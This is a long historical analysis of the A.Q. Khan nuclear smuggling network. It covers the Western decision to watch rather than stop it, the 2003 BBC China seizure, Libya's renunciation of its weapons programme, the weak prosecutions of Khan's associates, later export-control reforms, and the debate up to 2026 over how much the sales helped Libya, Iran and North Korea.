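Tenet wrote in his memoirs that the natural instinct on finding signs of nuclear smuggling is to act at once, but he thought the CIA had to wait until it could remove the network "both root and branch", or it would grow back. William Tobey, who served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former officials about the case. He writes in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) that the CIA tried to watch Khan so closely that he could pose little danger.

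Corera's less flattering explanation is that British and American officials argued for a long time about how to stop Khan and got stuck. They considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and ruled it out. They did not know how to stop all the traders at once, or how to persuade other governments to act on secret information. After September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and was giving much of its attention to the coming war in Iraq. The officials therefore waited partly as a strategy and partly because they had no good alternative.

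Britain may have had an early chance to disrupt the network. According to Dawn, the British customs investigator Atif Amin found evidence in 2000 that the network was supplying Libya, but MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, took him off the case. A customs investigation could have closed some of the companies involved, but it could also have alerted Khan that he was being watched.

By waiting, the agencies learned the names of front companies, banks and shipping firms, and located factories on three continents. Late in the network's life, the agencies overheard traders saying that Khan had another customer, but never identified that customer with certainty. Tenet recalls that the CIA thought Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When his officers mentioned this to the Libyans, they answered, "We thought the price was $200 million!" (quoted in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, 2023). The higher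 figure may come from this anecdote.

Meanwhile the deliveries continued. The table compares what the Joint Intelligence Committee had concluded with what Libya later declared to the IAEA.

| Date | British assessment | Deliveries to Libya |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Khan linked to enrichment equipment for a customer thought to be Libya | – |
| September 2000 | Network expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts | Two L-2s and two small cylinders of UF6 |
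| February 2001 | Tracking continues | One large cylinder of UF6 |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Tracking continues | Weapon documents |
| July 2002 | Network central to all aspects of Libya's weapons programme | – |
| From December 2002 | Growing concern about Libya's progress | L-2 parts, none of them rotating |

The centrifuge parts did little lasting harm, because Libya could not assemble them and the United States took them away in 2004. But a weapon design also reached Tripoli, which suggests that close surveillance had not made Khan harmless. According to Corera, members of the network were also copying the centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai from 2002. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and earlier arrests might have prevented some of the copying.

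Tobey also counts Iran's gains among the harms of waiting, but Iran made most of its known purchases before 2000. The decision to wait was easier to defend in 2000, when Khan still ran KRL and the agencies had incomplete information about his partners. By the summer of 2002, the agencies knew about the production in Malaysia, the associates in Dubai and the customer. The British decided only in 2003 that letting Khan continue had become too dangerous.

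The export licensing system was supposed to catch such orders, but it had not stopped this one. In the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, calls this a "massive failure" of export controls.

### From Malaysia to Taranto

In August 2003 five containers of parts from SCOPE left Malaysia by sea. Satellites tracked them to Dubai, where the network relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to the freighter BBC China, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. American officials told reporters they discovered its cargo in late September. They may have been tracking the containers for weeks before learning which ship would take them to Libya.

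The ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya when the United States, with help from the German government and the shipping company, diverted it to southern Italy. An American naval vessel escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). RUSI dates its arrival in Taranto to 4 October, while Tobey gives 3 October. The simplest explanation is that the ship changed course on the 3rd and docked on the 4th.

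In Taranto, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, far more than the $3.4 million that SCOPE was due for its entire order. They may have based their figure on what Libya was paying.

The governments involved kept the seizure secret for almost three months. The Wall Street Journal broke the story at the end of December, after Libya had renounced its programme. In January a member of parliament asked what British officials had done, and the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, declined to say (Hansard, 2004).

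The BBC China's German ownership is well supported, but its flag is less certain. RUSI and Tobey call the ship "German-flagged", the term used in the parliamentary question. Other accounts say only that it was German or German-owned, and DW names the owner as BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg. None of these accounts cites a ship register, and shipowners often register vessels abroad. Even Tobey says Germany's consent was needed because the owners lived there. The flag would have mattered more if the Americans had boarded the ship on the high seas, where a ship is generally under the authority of the country that registered it. Instead, the owner cooperated and officials searched the ship in an Italian port.

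### The container they missed

The sixth container of L-2 parts reached Libya in March 2004. Inspectors had been working there since December, and the Americans had just removed the last of the known centrifuge equipment. The IAEA learned of the delivery because Libya reported it.

Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) says the container came from Malaysia. But according to Business Recorder (2004), an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters that the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. A Turkish origin would help explain why the agencies missed the container. They had followed the shipment from SCOPE and asked the captain for particular containers, so they could easily have overlooked one from a different workshop.

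IAEA officials told Arms Control Today that the container had been on the BBC China when the authorities searched the ship. If so, the container took five months to make a journey that should have taken two days. It may have spent part of that time in another port, but there is no record of that in these accounts. A diplomat warned at the time that more of Libya's old orders might still be on their way.

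### What moved Libya

In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached, Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that the country wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met Libyan representatives in April, May and August but made little progress. In early September they met Qaddafi in Tripoli. He said he wanted to "clean the file", but became agitated when they mentioned inspections. He said he would accept "visits" by experts, but no one set a date for them.

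On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the BBC China. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The order did predate the talks, but the containers had left Malaysia five months after Libya approached MI6. Libya then agreed to a visit by American and British experts, who arrived on 19 October.

American officials gave the seizure much of the credit for Libya's decision. John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said it had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". The timing partly supports him, because Libya accepted a date for the visit within days of learning that it had been caught. But the talks were already under way, and the seizure did not produce a full confession. The experts left on 29 October knowing that the Libyans were still hiding nuclear work. On 20 November Kappes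 and his colleague presented more evidence, including a recording of Khan. The Libyans did not admit to a nuclear weapons programme or disclose the weapon design until a second visit, in December.

IAEA officials believed instead that Qaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself, to show good faith. This is unlikely, because Libya would then have had no reason to make excuses for it on 7 October. The CIA and MI6 had also kept the IAEA out of the talks, so its officials had little direct knowledge of them.

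*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on Libya's decision, explains why pressure alone had not worked. American air strikes in 1986 had shown Qaddafi that the threat of force was real, and the September 2001 attacks made it more credible, yet he kept expanding the nuclear programme. The chapter argues that he feared Washington would punish him even if he gave in. Until the late 1990s he was right, because the United States wanted to remove him. That changed after Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1999. The UN suspended its sanctions, while the United States kept its own as leverage over Libya's weapons. Qaddafi still suspected a trap, and told his foreign minister in 2003, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

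On this view, the seizure helped by showing Qaddafi how much the other side already knew. According to the chapter, Libya repeatedly confessed only to what the Americans and British had already discovered. Saif later said that the secrecy around the seizure had convinced his father that Washington did not mean to humiliate him. A public announcement in October might have ended the talks.

The seizure is best understood as breaking a deadlock over inspections in a negotiation that Libya had started for its own reasons. Libya badly needed foreign investment, as its oil output had fallen to half its 1970s peak. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme, and Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The war certainly frightened Qaddafi, but the capture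 is a poor explanation for his decision. By then Libya had already shown the experts most of its programme, and according to the chapter the pictures of Saddam made Qaddafi hesitate.

On 16 December negotiators in London spent six hours on the wording of a public statement. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned Qaddafi on the 18th, and Libya's foreign minister announced the end of the programme on the 19th. The news alarmed the suppliers in South Africa. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) quotes text messages between Wisser and Meyer, including "They fed us to the dogs" and "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

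### Credit for the Proliferation Security Initiative

In May 2003 Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which countries agree to help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related goods. American officials presented the BBC China seizure as its first success. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment.

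John Wolf, then in charge of nonproliferation at the State Department, disagreed. He said the operation was "separate" from the initiative and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan, according to Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. A foreign official who knew about the operation said the same. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program".

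On 27 May 2005 Rice called the seizure a very important success of the initiative, and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. Four days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Her colleague Stephen Rademaker argued that it was impossible to say whether an operation involving several member countries counted as a PSI operation, which would make the claim of success impossible to test. The Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reports that Robert Joseph, one of the initiative's architects, was still implying in 2008 that it deserved the credit.

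The strongest testimony that the initiative mattered comes from Kappes, who told Tobey that it was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". He and Tenet may have been talking about different stages of the operation. The agencies had been following the network for years, and the initiative was too new to have helped find the shipment. It could have helped in October, when the United States needed quick cooperation from Germany and Italy, both members. Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway, but that the initiative made it easier. This is plausible, though Boese points out that the initiative gave its members no new legal powers and that Germany had stopped such shipments before.

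### Khan's confession and pardon

The Americans spoke to Musharraf before they stopped the ship, because seizing it would alert Khan. On 24 September 2003 Bush met Musharraf in New York and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet brought blueprints and drawings that should have been locked in a vault in Islamabad. "A. Q. Khan is betraying your country," he told Musharraf. The Americans had decided that accusing Khan of treason would carry more weight in Pakistan than accusing him of spreading nuclear weapons.

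Musharraf later called his meeting with Tenet one of his most embarrassing moments as president. Tobey, citing Tenet's memoirs, reports that Musharraf answered, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." Lawler remembers a much angrier response, quoted in the headline of Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). Tenet's version is probably more reliable, because Tenet was in the room and wrote it down much sooner.

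Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, brought Musharraf further evidence on 6 October, but Khan kept his post as presidential adviser for almost four more months. He was a national hero, and Musharraf was wary of crossing him. In December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear weapons programme. Its centrifuges and weapon documents could be traced to Pakistan, which made it harder for Musharraf to delay acting. At the end of January 2004 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf, and Khan lost the post.

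In his televised confession on 4 February, Khan offered his "deepest regrets and unqualified apologies to a traumatised nation". Corera describes the confession and the next day's pardon as a deal that Khan's friends had negotiated. Khan would confess and stay under house arrest in Islamabad, and Pakistan would not hand him over to the Americans or anyone else. He was in a good position to bargain because, according to Corera, he knew who else might have been aware of the sales and had smuggled some of his evidence out of the country as insurance.

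Lawler now says Pakistani generals were on Khan's payroll, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). If he is right, the pardon protected them as well, because it spared Khan a trial where he could have named them.

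## Prosecutions, surviving copies and new rules, from 2004

Khan had dealt with every known customer, but because he was pardoned, he never faced a court. Other governments pursued the intermediaries. In June 2007, Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, told a US congressional hearing that only a handful of the 40 or so people publicly identified as Khan's associates were in prison (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, 2007). Later convictions added very little prison time.

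### Sentences and acquittals

| Country | Person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years (2008), after a plea bargain |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | 50 months (2012), already served |
| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | 41 months (2012), almost all already served |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | 24 months, suspended (2012) |
| Switzerland | Engineer who worked for Marco Tinner | Acquitted (2014) |
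| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years, suspended (2007), after a guilty plea |
| South Africa | Johan Meyer | Charges dropped (2004) in return for testimony |
| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | Held without trial from 2004, released in 2008 |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | One year, eight months of it suspended (2005), for exports to Pakistan |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan | Pardoned (2004), under house arrest until 2009 |
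| Pakistan | KRL staff and others | At least 26 questioned, no known prosecutions |

The Tinners pleaded guilty to helping with the manufacture of nuclear weapons, an offence that carries up to ten years in Switzerland. AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012) gives the three sentences. According to ABC News' *Court Finds 3 Swiss Guilty of Aiding Nuclear Ring* (2012), the brothers' terms were shorter than the time they had already spent in custody, and the plea bargain gave the family credit for cooperating with the CIA. The dates in the Swiss federal criminal court's judgment, the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), show that Urs had spent about 50 and a half months in German and Swiss custody, and Marco about 40 and a half. Marco's sentence was therefore about two weeks longer than his detention, not shorter as ABC News reported, but the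 two sides probably chose the terms to fit the time served because they match so closely.

Lerch's case ended similarly. His first trial collapsed in 2006 because Swiss authorities had not forwarded evidence and the defence could not see German intelligence material. At the second, in October 2008, he pleaded guilty in exchange for a sentence of no more than six years, according to an American embassy cable published by Scoop. He admitted helping to design and produce the pipework in South Africa. Prosecutors said he had sold his expertise for €3.5 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. Deutsche Welle's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reports that his lawyers expected him to go free at once because he had spent 21 months in custody before the trial.

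Wisser received the longest sentence but did not have to serve it in prison. Slebos served four months for supplying Pakistan rather than Khan's foreign customers. In Japan, the former president of Mitutoyo and four other executives pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting equipment that later turned up in Libya. South Korean courts twice acquitted a trading company because prosecutors could not prove its intent. Britain never charged Griffin or his son. Jireh, one of the two Turkish suppliers Tahir had named, died in 2004 after his arrest.

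### Why the cases were so weak

The network had not broken any law in some of the countries it used. Malaysian police concluded that Tahir had committed no offence there, so the government held him under a security law that allowed detention without trial. Pakistan had no export-control law under which to charge Khan. That was one argument against a public trial when officials considered it in early 2004. Another was the risk that he would reveal state secrets. Pakistan had also never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the sales did not put Pakistan in breach of it.

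Even good export laws could be hard to apply. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes the defence of Ernst Piffl, a German who had supplied KRL with centrifuge parts. He argued in the 1990s that he had delivered plain pipes that still needed finishing, and that unfinished goods were not on the control list. The court convicted him anyway in 1998, but his argument shows why suppliers liked to ship half-made parts.

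Prosecutors also had to prove what a defendant knew. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* explains that German law allowed up to 15 years in prison for nuclear exports by a member of a group committed to such work. But the government could not prove that Lerch had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme. By the end of the trial, the prosecutor said that Lerch had not belonged to Khan's network. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. According to BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*, South Africa had told the IAEA the year before that Lerch was a main actor in Libya's attempt to get an enrichment plant. The prosecutor's statement makes more sense as part of a plea bargain than as a finding about the network.

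Secret services had helped to expose the network, but their involvement made it harder to convict its members. A Dutch court excluded evidence found in searches of Slebos's offices because intelligence officers had taken part. In August 2007, the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue possible spying offences connected with the Tinner case. The charges that reached court covered the family's work only up to 18 June 2003, three days before the CIA visited Marco. The judges therefore never had to decide whether anything the family did after that visit was a crime or part of an American operation.

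Albright told the same congressional hearing that national prosecutors were reluctant to work together. The Swiss did try, sending 22 requests for legal help to 17 countries between 2004 and 2007. Fitzpatrick thought the underlying problem was that most countries did not regard breaking export controls as a serious crime.

Khan, the most important witness, was in Islamabad. Pakistan passed him written questions from the IAEA, the United States and several other governments, but by 2006 it had stopped supplying answers, saying that his interrogation was complete. In spring 2006 it released Muhammad Farooq, a former director at KRL and the last of Khan's Pakistani associates still in detention, and a spokesman then declared the matter closed.

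On 10 December 2003, before his arrest, Khan wrote his wife a letter that named Iran, Libya and North Korea and blamed Pakistan's generals. He told her to "take a tough stand" if the government moved against him. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) quotes the letter, in which Khan claimed that one general had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea through him. He was already blaming the army two months before he publicly took sole responsibility. He wrote the letter to protect himself, so it is not independent evidence against the generals.

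Khan's confinement loosened in 2008 as Musharraf lost power, and in February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen. The government kept restricting his travel, but he gave interviews and wrote newspaper columns in which he increasingly blamed foreigners for the sales. He died in Islamabad on 10 October 2021 and received a state funeral. No foreign investigator is known to have questioned him in person.

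### Files that nobody can count

Inspectors could weigh Libya's uranium and count its centrifuges, but they had no comparable way to check how many copies of a drawing existed. The IAEA wrote in its 2008 report that members of the network had access to a substantial amount of sensitive information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers. Some members also held documents on shaping uranium metal and testing weapon components, which were more up to date than a related document inspectors had found in Iran. This suggests that the network had continued to collect or improve its material after the first sale to Iran, and that its members held information their known customers may never have received.

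A senior IAEA official told Albright that Khan had put together packages of equipment and documents, often digital, each covering one step towards a weapon. Customers could buy one or several. Selling in packages was efficient for the seller, but it also means that the full set of documents could be spread among people who each had a different part.

The Tinners held one of the largest known collections. Swiss police had seized computers, papers and data from the family and from companies linked to it. On 12 November 2007 the justice minister told the government that merely possessing these files was a serious problem for the country. The United States wanted Switzerland either to hand them over or to destroy them completely. Two days later the government ordered the police to destroy them under IAEA supervision, even though the ministry had warned that the case against the family would then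 probably collapse. The police destroyed the last papers on 6 June 2008.

The government reasonably feared that the designs would leak, but a parliamentary committee later found the decision to destroy them disproportionate. The destruction was also incomplete. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor came across a copy of a 2006 police report in an archive, with 39 binders of attachments. The find helped save the case. The original disks and the police's electronic copies of them were gone, but the government had overlooked the binders in its own custody, even though it kept good records and had every reason to be thorough. Investigators had far less chance of finding every copy that a trader in Dubai might have made.

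The missing files also affected a later trial. Prosecutors accused an engineer of developing a control system for 64 centrifuges on Marco Tinner's behalf between June and September 2003. His lawyer asked the court to stop the case, arguing that the government had destroyed chat messages between the two men that could have cleared the engineer. According to the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014), the judge refused but accepted that a lack of evidence must count in favour of the accused. Swissinfo reports that the court acquitted the engineer, who said the system was for civilian use, and awarded him 35,000 francs in compensation.

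Many other copies existed outside Switzerland. The IAEA has kept Libya's weapon documents under seal, but Iran and North Korea had centrifuge drawings, and South African investigators seized blueprints for plant equipment during the Wisser case. Recovering a digital file, including one that contains model weights, does not show whether the suspect or someone else kept another copy.

At the 2007 hearing, David Scott, a member of Congress, said the technology had "almost become public domain". Albright was more optimistic about recovering it. He pointed out that the designs had not appeared on the internet, and thought smugglers would guard them closely because they were valuable only while few people had them. If he is right, recovering a set from one seller may prevent further sales even if other copies survive. But a seller who wants to keep the designs exclusive can still sell them to one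 more customer.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The United States had first proposed it in September 2003, shortly before the seizure of the BBC China. The resolution requires every state to have effective export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Until then, the main rules on nuclear exports had come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary club of exporting countries. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to it, which was part of their appeal to Tahir. The resolution applies to all states, so Albright and Hinderstein describe it as a remedy for the NSG's limited membership. It also closes the gap that left Malaysian police with no offence to charge.

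Implementation of the resolution was slow at first. In 2007 Fitzpatrick called the follow-through "feeble to the point of negligence". He thought the resolution's major defect was that it had no means of verification, and suggested that the IAEA verify compliance. In *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, the physicist Zia Mian (2007) notes that many developing countries thought such duties should come from a negotiated treaty and not from the Security Council.

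The laws have improved since then. The Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, so the two countries through which most of Libya's parts travelled now have a legal basis for stopping such shipments. In 2022 the Security Council extended the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee until November 2032. But the committee still has no inspectors and relies largely on governments' own reports, so its records are better evidence of which countries have passed laws than of which enforce them.

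### Catch-all controls

Control lists name particular goods, and the network had learned to buy goods that fell just outside them. Some of the machine tools for Libya's workshop were not on any list. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should adopt catch-all controls, which many already had. These controls let a government block the export of an unlisted item if it might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

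Under Swiss law, for example, an exporter who knows or suspects that unlisted goods are for nuclear weapons must report the sale and wait for a decision. Failing to report is only a minor offence, but an exporter who knowingly helps a weapons programme can face up to ten years in prison under a different law.

The weakness is that someone has to be suspicious. Albright told Congress that a trading company could buy goods by giving a false but believable use for them, then send them on without the supplier's knowledge. Few suppliers had the resources to check every trader. According to Fitzpatrick, too many countries also exempted goods that were only passing through or that stayed in a free-trade zone. The network had moved goods through Dubai in this way.

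NSG membership didn't guarantee good controls either. South Africa and Turkey were both members when companies there were working on the Libyan order. Albright and Hinderstein point out that membership even helped these companies, because suppliers in other NSG countries could sell to them with almost no checks on where the goods would end up.

The NSG now has 48 members, but Malaysia, the Emirates and Pakistan still do not belong. It has no inspectors of its own and decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia or China, can block a change. Catch-all controls are now a normal part of members' export laws, but how well they work depends on each country's licensing officers and on whether companies report odd requests.

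### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. The later exposure of the Khan network strengthened the case for making the protocol universal. Traditional inspections concentrate on the material and sites that a state has declared. Under the protocol, a state must provide more information and let inspectors visit more places, which improves the chance of finding a secret plant such as Iran's at Natanz.

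A state must also report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the buyer's government must confirm them if the agency asks. Albright and Hinderstein thought this did not go far enough, because smugglers were more likely to get an export licence for ordinary industrial goods by falsely describing the buyer. The protocol does not require states to report those sales.

The protocol was in force in more than 140 states by 2025, but it remains voluntary. In 2007 Brazil was the only NSG member opposed to making it a condition for buying civilian nuclear technology. In 2011 the group agreed on a compromise for enrichment technology that accepts a regional inspection system like the one Brazil shares with Argentina. Khan's two remaining customers are the most obvious gaps in its coverage. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors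 in 2009. Pakistan has no protocol in force and keeps its military plants closed to inspectors.

### Pakistan's own reforms

In 2000, while Khan still headed KRL, Pakistan set up a National Command Authority to oversee its nuclear forces and laboratories. Its secretariat, the army-run Strategic Plans Division, took control of the laboratories' security and finances, so the next head of KRL would not be free, as Khan had been, to hire his own guards and ship what he liked. In September 2004 parliament passed an export-control law with sentences of up to 14 years, which closed the legal gap that had helped Khan avoid a trial.

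Outsiders have little way to judge how well these reforms work, because the military still runs the system and decides what to publish about it. Mian argued in 2007 that appeals to "trust us" could not replace parliamentary oversight, independent courts and a free press. No later sale on the scale of Khan's has come to light, but that is only moderate evidence that the controls work, because nearly 17 years passed between his first known sale to Iran and his public confession.

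The reforms were also meant to stop exports, but Pakistan kept buying abroad for itself. An official at a European company told Albright that he saw no drop in Pakistan's illicit orders after Khan's arrest. As recently as December 2024, the United States sanctioned a Pakistani state agency and three Karachi companies over purchases for the country's missile programme. The export business had grown out of a buying network like this, and Pakistan still has a use for people who know how to get around other countries' export controls.

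### A fourth customer

The IAEA eventually traced almost all the parts Tahir's operation had made or bought, but some of the network's records described goods that inspectors never found in Libya, Dubai or Malaysia. Heinonen, who led the investigation, told Pollack the goods might have been destroyed, dumped or put into storage. He also said that members of the network used the phrase "the fourth customer" among themselves, and that the agency never learned whom they meant.

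The missing goods may have included the most important parts, the rotors. The Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market* says an IAEA investigator had found that rotors for an advanced centrifuge, meant for the Libyan project, reached Khan's operation in Dubai. Libya never received any. If the report is right, the network did find someone to make at least some of the L-2's rotors, and they disappeared after reaching Dubai.

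Investigators looked mainly at the Middle East because Khan had travelled there often. Syria was an early suspect. Its president, Bashar al-Assad, said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in 2001. Satellite photographs showed a building in the Syrian town of Hasakah that resembled the plans for Libya's enrichment plant, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Kuwait also came under suspicion, but investigators found no solid evidence of a sale in any of these cases.

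Pollack proposes a more surprising candidate, India. He notes that only Iran, North Korea and India are known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's, and that Iran and North Korea were Khan's customers. In 2006 the Institute for Science and International Security revealed that India had advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts. The documents it gave potential suppliers showed a design very close to the German G-2, and so to the P-2. According to a South African court document, Wisser supplied specialised equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s.

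This is good evidence that India and Pakistan shared a supplier, but it does not show that Khan approved a sale to India, the country he had built the bomb to oppose. Wisser or Lerch could have dealt with India without telling him, and Khan at first suggested something similar to his interrogators. The design could also have leaked from Europe. India was experimenting with these centrifuges by 1992, so an early sale of designs would not explain what happened to parts that the network made for Libya a decade later.

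The missing goods may not have gone to a new customer. In the 1990s the network sent Iran equipment that Libya had ordered, and it could have diverted a later shipment to Iran or North Korea. Traders might also have thrown parts away or hidden them once the arrests began. The phrase Heinonen heard is harder to explain, but it could refer to a buyer who was still negotiating and never received anything. The evidence that shipments went missing is therefore much stronger than the evidence of a completed sale to a fourth country.

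## How far the sales advanced the buyers: the debate from 2004 to 2026

Analysts still disagree about what the Khan network's three known customers, Libya, Iran and North Korea, gained from it. They disagree mostly about how much sooner, if at all, the sales enabled each country to enrich uranium. Nobody can say what a fourth customer would have gained.

To judge how far the sales advanced a country, analysts compare when it reached a given stage with when it would have got there without Khan. Inspectors can often establish the first date, but analysts have to estimate the second from other countries' programmes or from what the buyer could do at the time. The result also depends on which stage they choose. Spinning one centrifuge is much easier than running thousands in cascades, and writers who measure different stages can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

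### How long each buyer took

| Buyer | Deliveries from the network | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Parts in 1991, assembled P-1s in 1997 | Tested one machine by October 2000; had enriched no uranium by December 2003 | 3 years from the assembled machines to the test |
| Iran | Drawings and a few parts in 1987, parts for 500 P-1s in 1994–96 | Put UF6 into a machine in 1999; ran cascades at scale from about 2007 | About 20 years from the first sale, 11–13 from the second |
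| North Korea | About two dozen machines, probably in 1997–99 | Had a hall of about 2,000 machines by 2010 | At most 11–13 years |

Iran looks the slowest, but it made little effort in the first few years and had only three researchers on the project until 1993. The P-1 designs it bought in the 1980s were also incomplete, and it got fuller ones only in the mid-1990s, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Counting from that second sale, Iran took about as long as North Korea.

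Even with better drawings, Iran struggled to make and run centrifuges. It admitted having trouble making components, and it first put UF6 into a P-1 in 1999 (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). The gas for its tests came from China, not from Khan, and Iran made centrifuges itself at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran (from a study summarised in Dawn's *Iran made its own centrifuges*). By February 2006, Iran had run its machines only singly or in cascades of up to 20, many had broken, and it still had to repair its first cascade of 164 (Arms Control Wonk, 2006).

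Libya is the usual example of wasted help because it bought the most and enriched nothing. Iran had also enriched nothing six years after its own first purchase, though this comparison makes Libya look better than it should, since Libya received whole machines and never put uranium into any of them. Still, Libya's programme ended because Qaddafi gave it up, so its record doesn't show how far it could have gone with more time.

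The dates of North Korea's progress are the least certain. In 2006, Albright and Hinderstein reported that American officials thought it might be close to finishing a plant with thousands of centrifuges, but other governments and independent experts disagreed. In 2010, North Korea showed a modern-looking centrifuge hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. About 2,000 centrifuges appeared to be running, according to RUSI. North Korea may have started enriching uranium well before Hecker's visit, so the interval in the table is an upper limit.

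### Iran and North Korea up to late 2026

Both countries have since gone far beyond what Khan sold them. Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. According to RUSI, by 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium to various levels.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except possibly one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared to the IAEA. Diplomats believe this plant is in a tunnel network that was also a target, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

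A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but Iran's engineers have been building them for three decades and no longer need Khan's drawings.

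North Korea is still expanding its enrichment capacity. In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, that could hold up to 28 cascades. An enlarged annex at a second site, Kangson, had started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). By late October North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension it had begun only in mid-September, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) identifies the extended building as the original Yongbyon plant, which Hecker visited.

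The IAEA has to rely on satellite images and published material, including North Korea's own photographs. These are good evidence that the programme is growing but reveal little about how much Khan contributed to it. Both countries also bought a great deal illicitly on their own. RUSI notes that they used methods Khan had refined in the 1970s and 1980s, so they may have benefited from his example as well as from the goods he sold.

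### The case that the help was decisive

Albright and Hinderstein made the strongest claim in 2005, when they thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges at all without the network. A year later they wrote, more mildly, that Iran and Libya would have been "severely hindered" in seeking nuclear weapons without it. The later claim is easier to defend because it would still hold if Iran could have succeeded without the network, but later or at greater cost.

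Albright and Hinderstein mainly argue that even drawings and a few components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. A country that starts from nothing has to choose a design, find out which materials work and discover its mistakes by breaking machines. Iran still broke machines, but it knew that Pakistan had made the same design work. They also infer from the size of Iran's mid-1990s order that it had settled on a design and was ready to build a pilot plant.

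In 2005 they estimated that Libya could have finished its plant in four or five years if the network had stayed hidden. In 2006 they wrote that it could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium late in the decade. Even on this estimate, Libya would have needed at least ten years from the arrival of its first assembled machines. The estimate also assumes that the network would have solved the problems still open in 2003, when Libya had no L-2 rotors, no training in running a cascade and no plant to make UF6.

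Albright and Hinderstein worked from inspection reports and investigations of the suppliers. This is a good way to find out what a buyer depended on, but a weaker guide to what the buyer would have done without the network, because they did not compare Iran or Libya with countries that had no such supplier. They also did not estimate how many years Iran saved. They were arguing for tighter export controls, which are easier to justify if the network did great damage.

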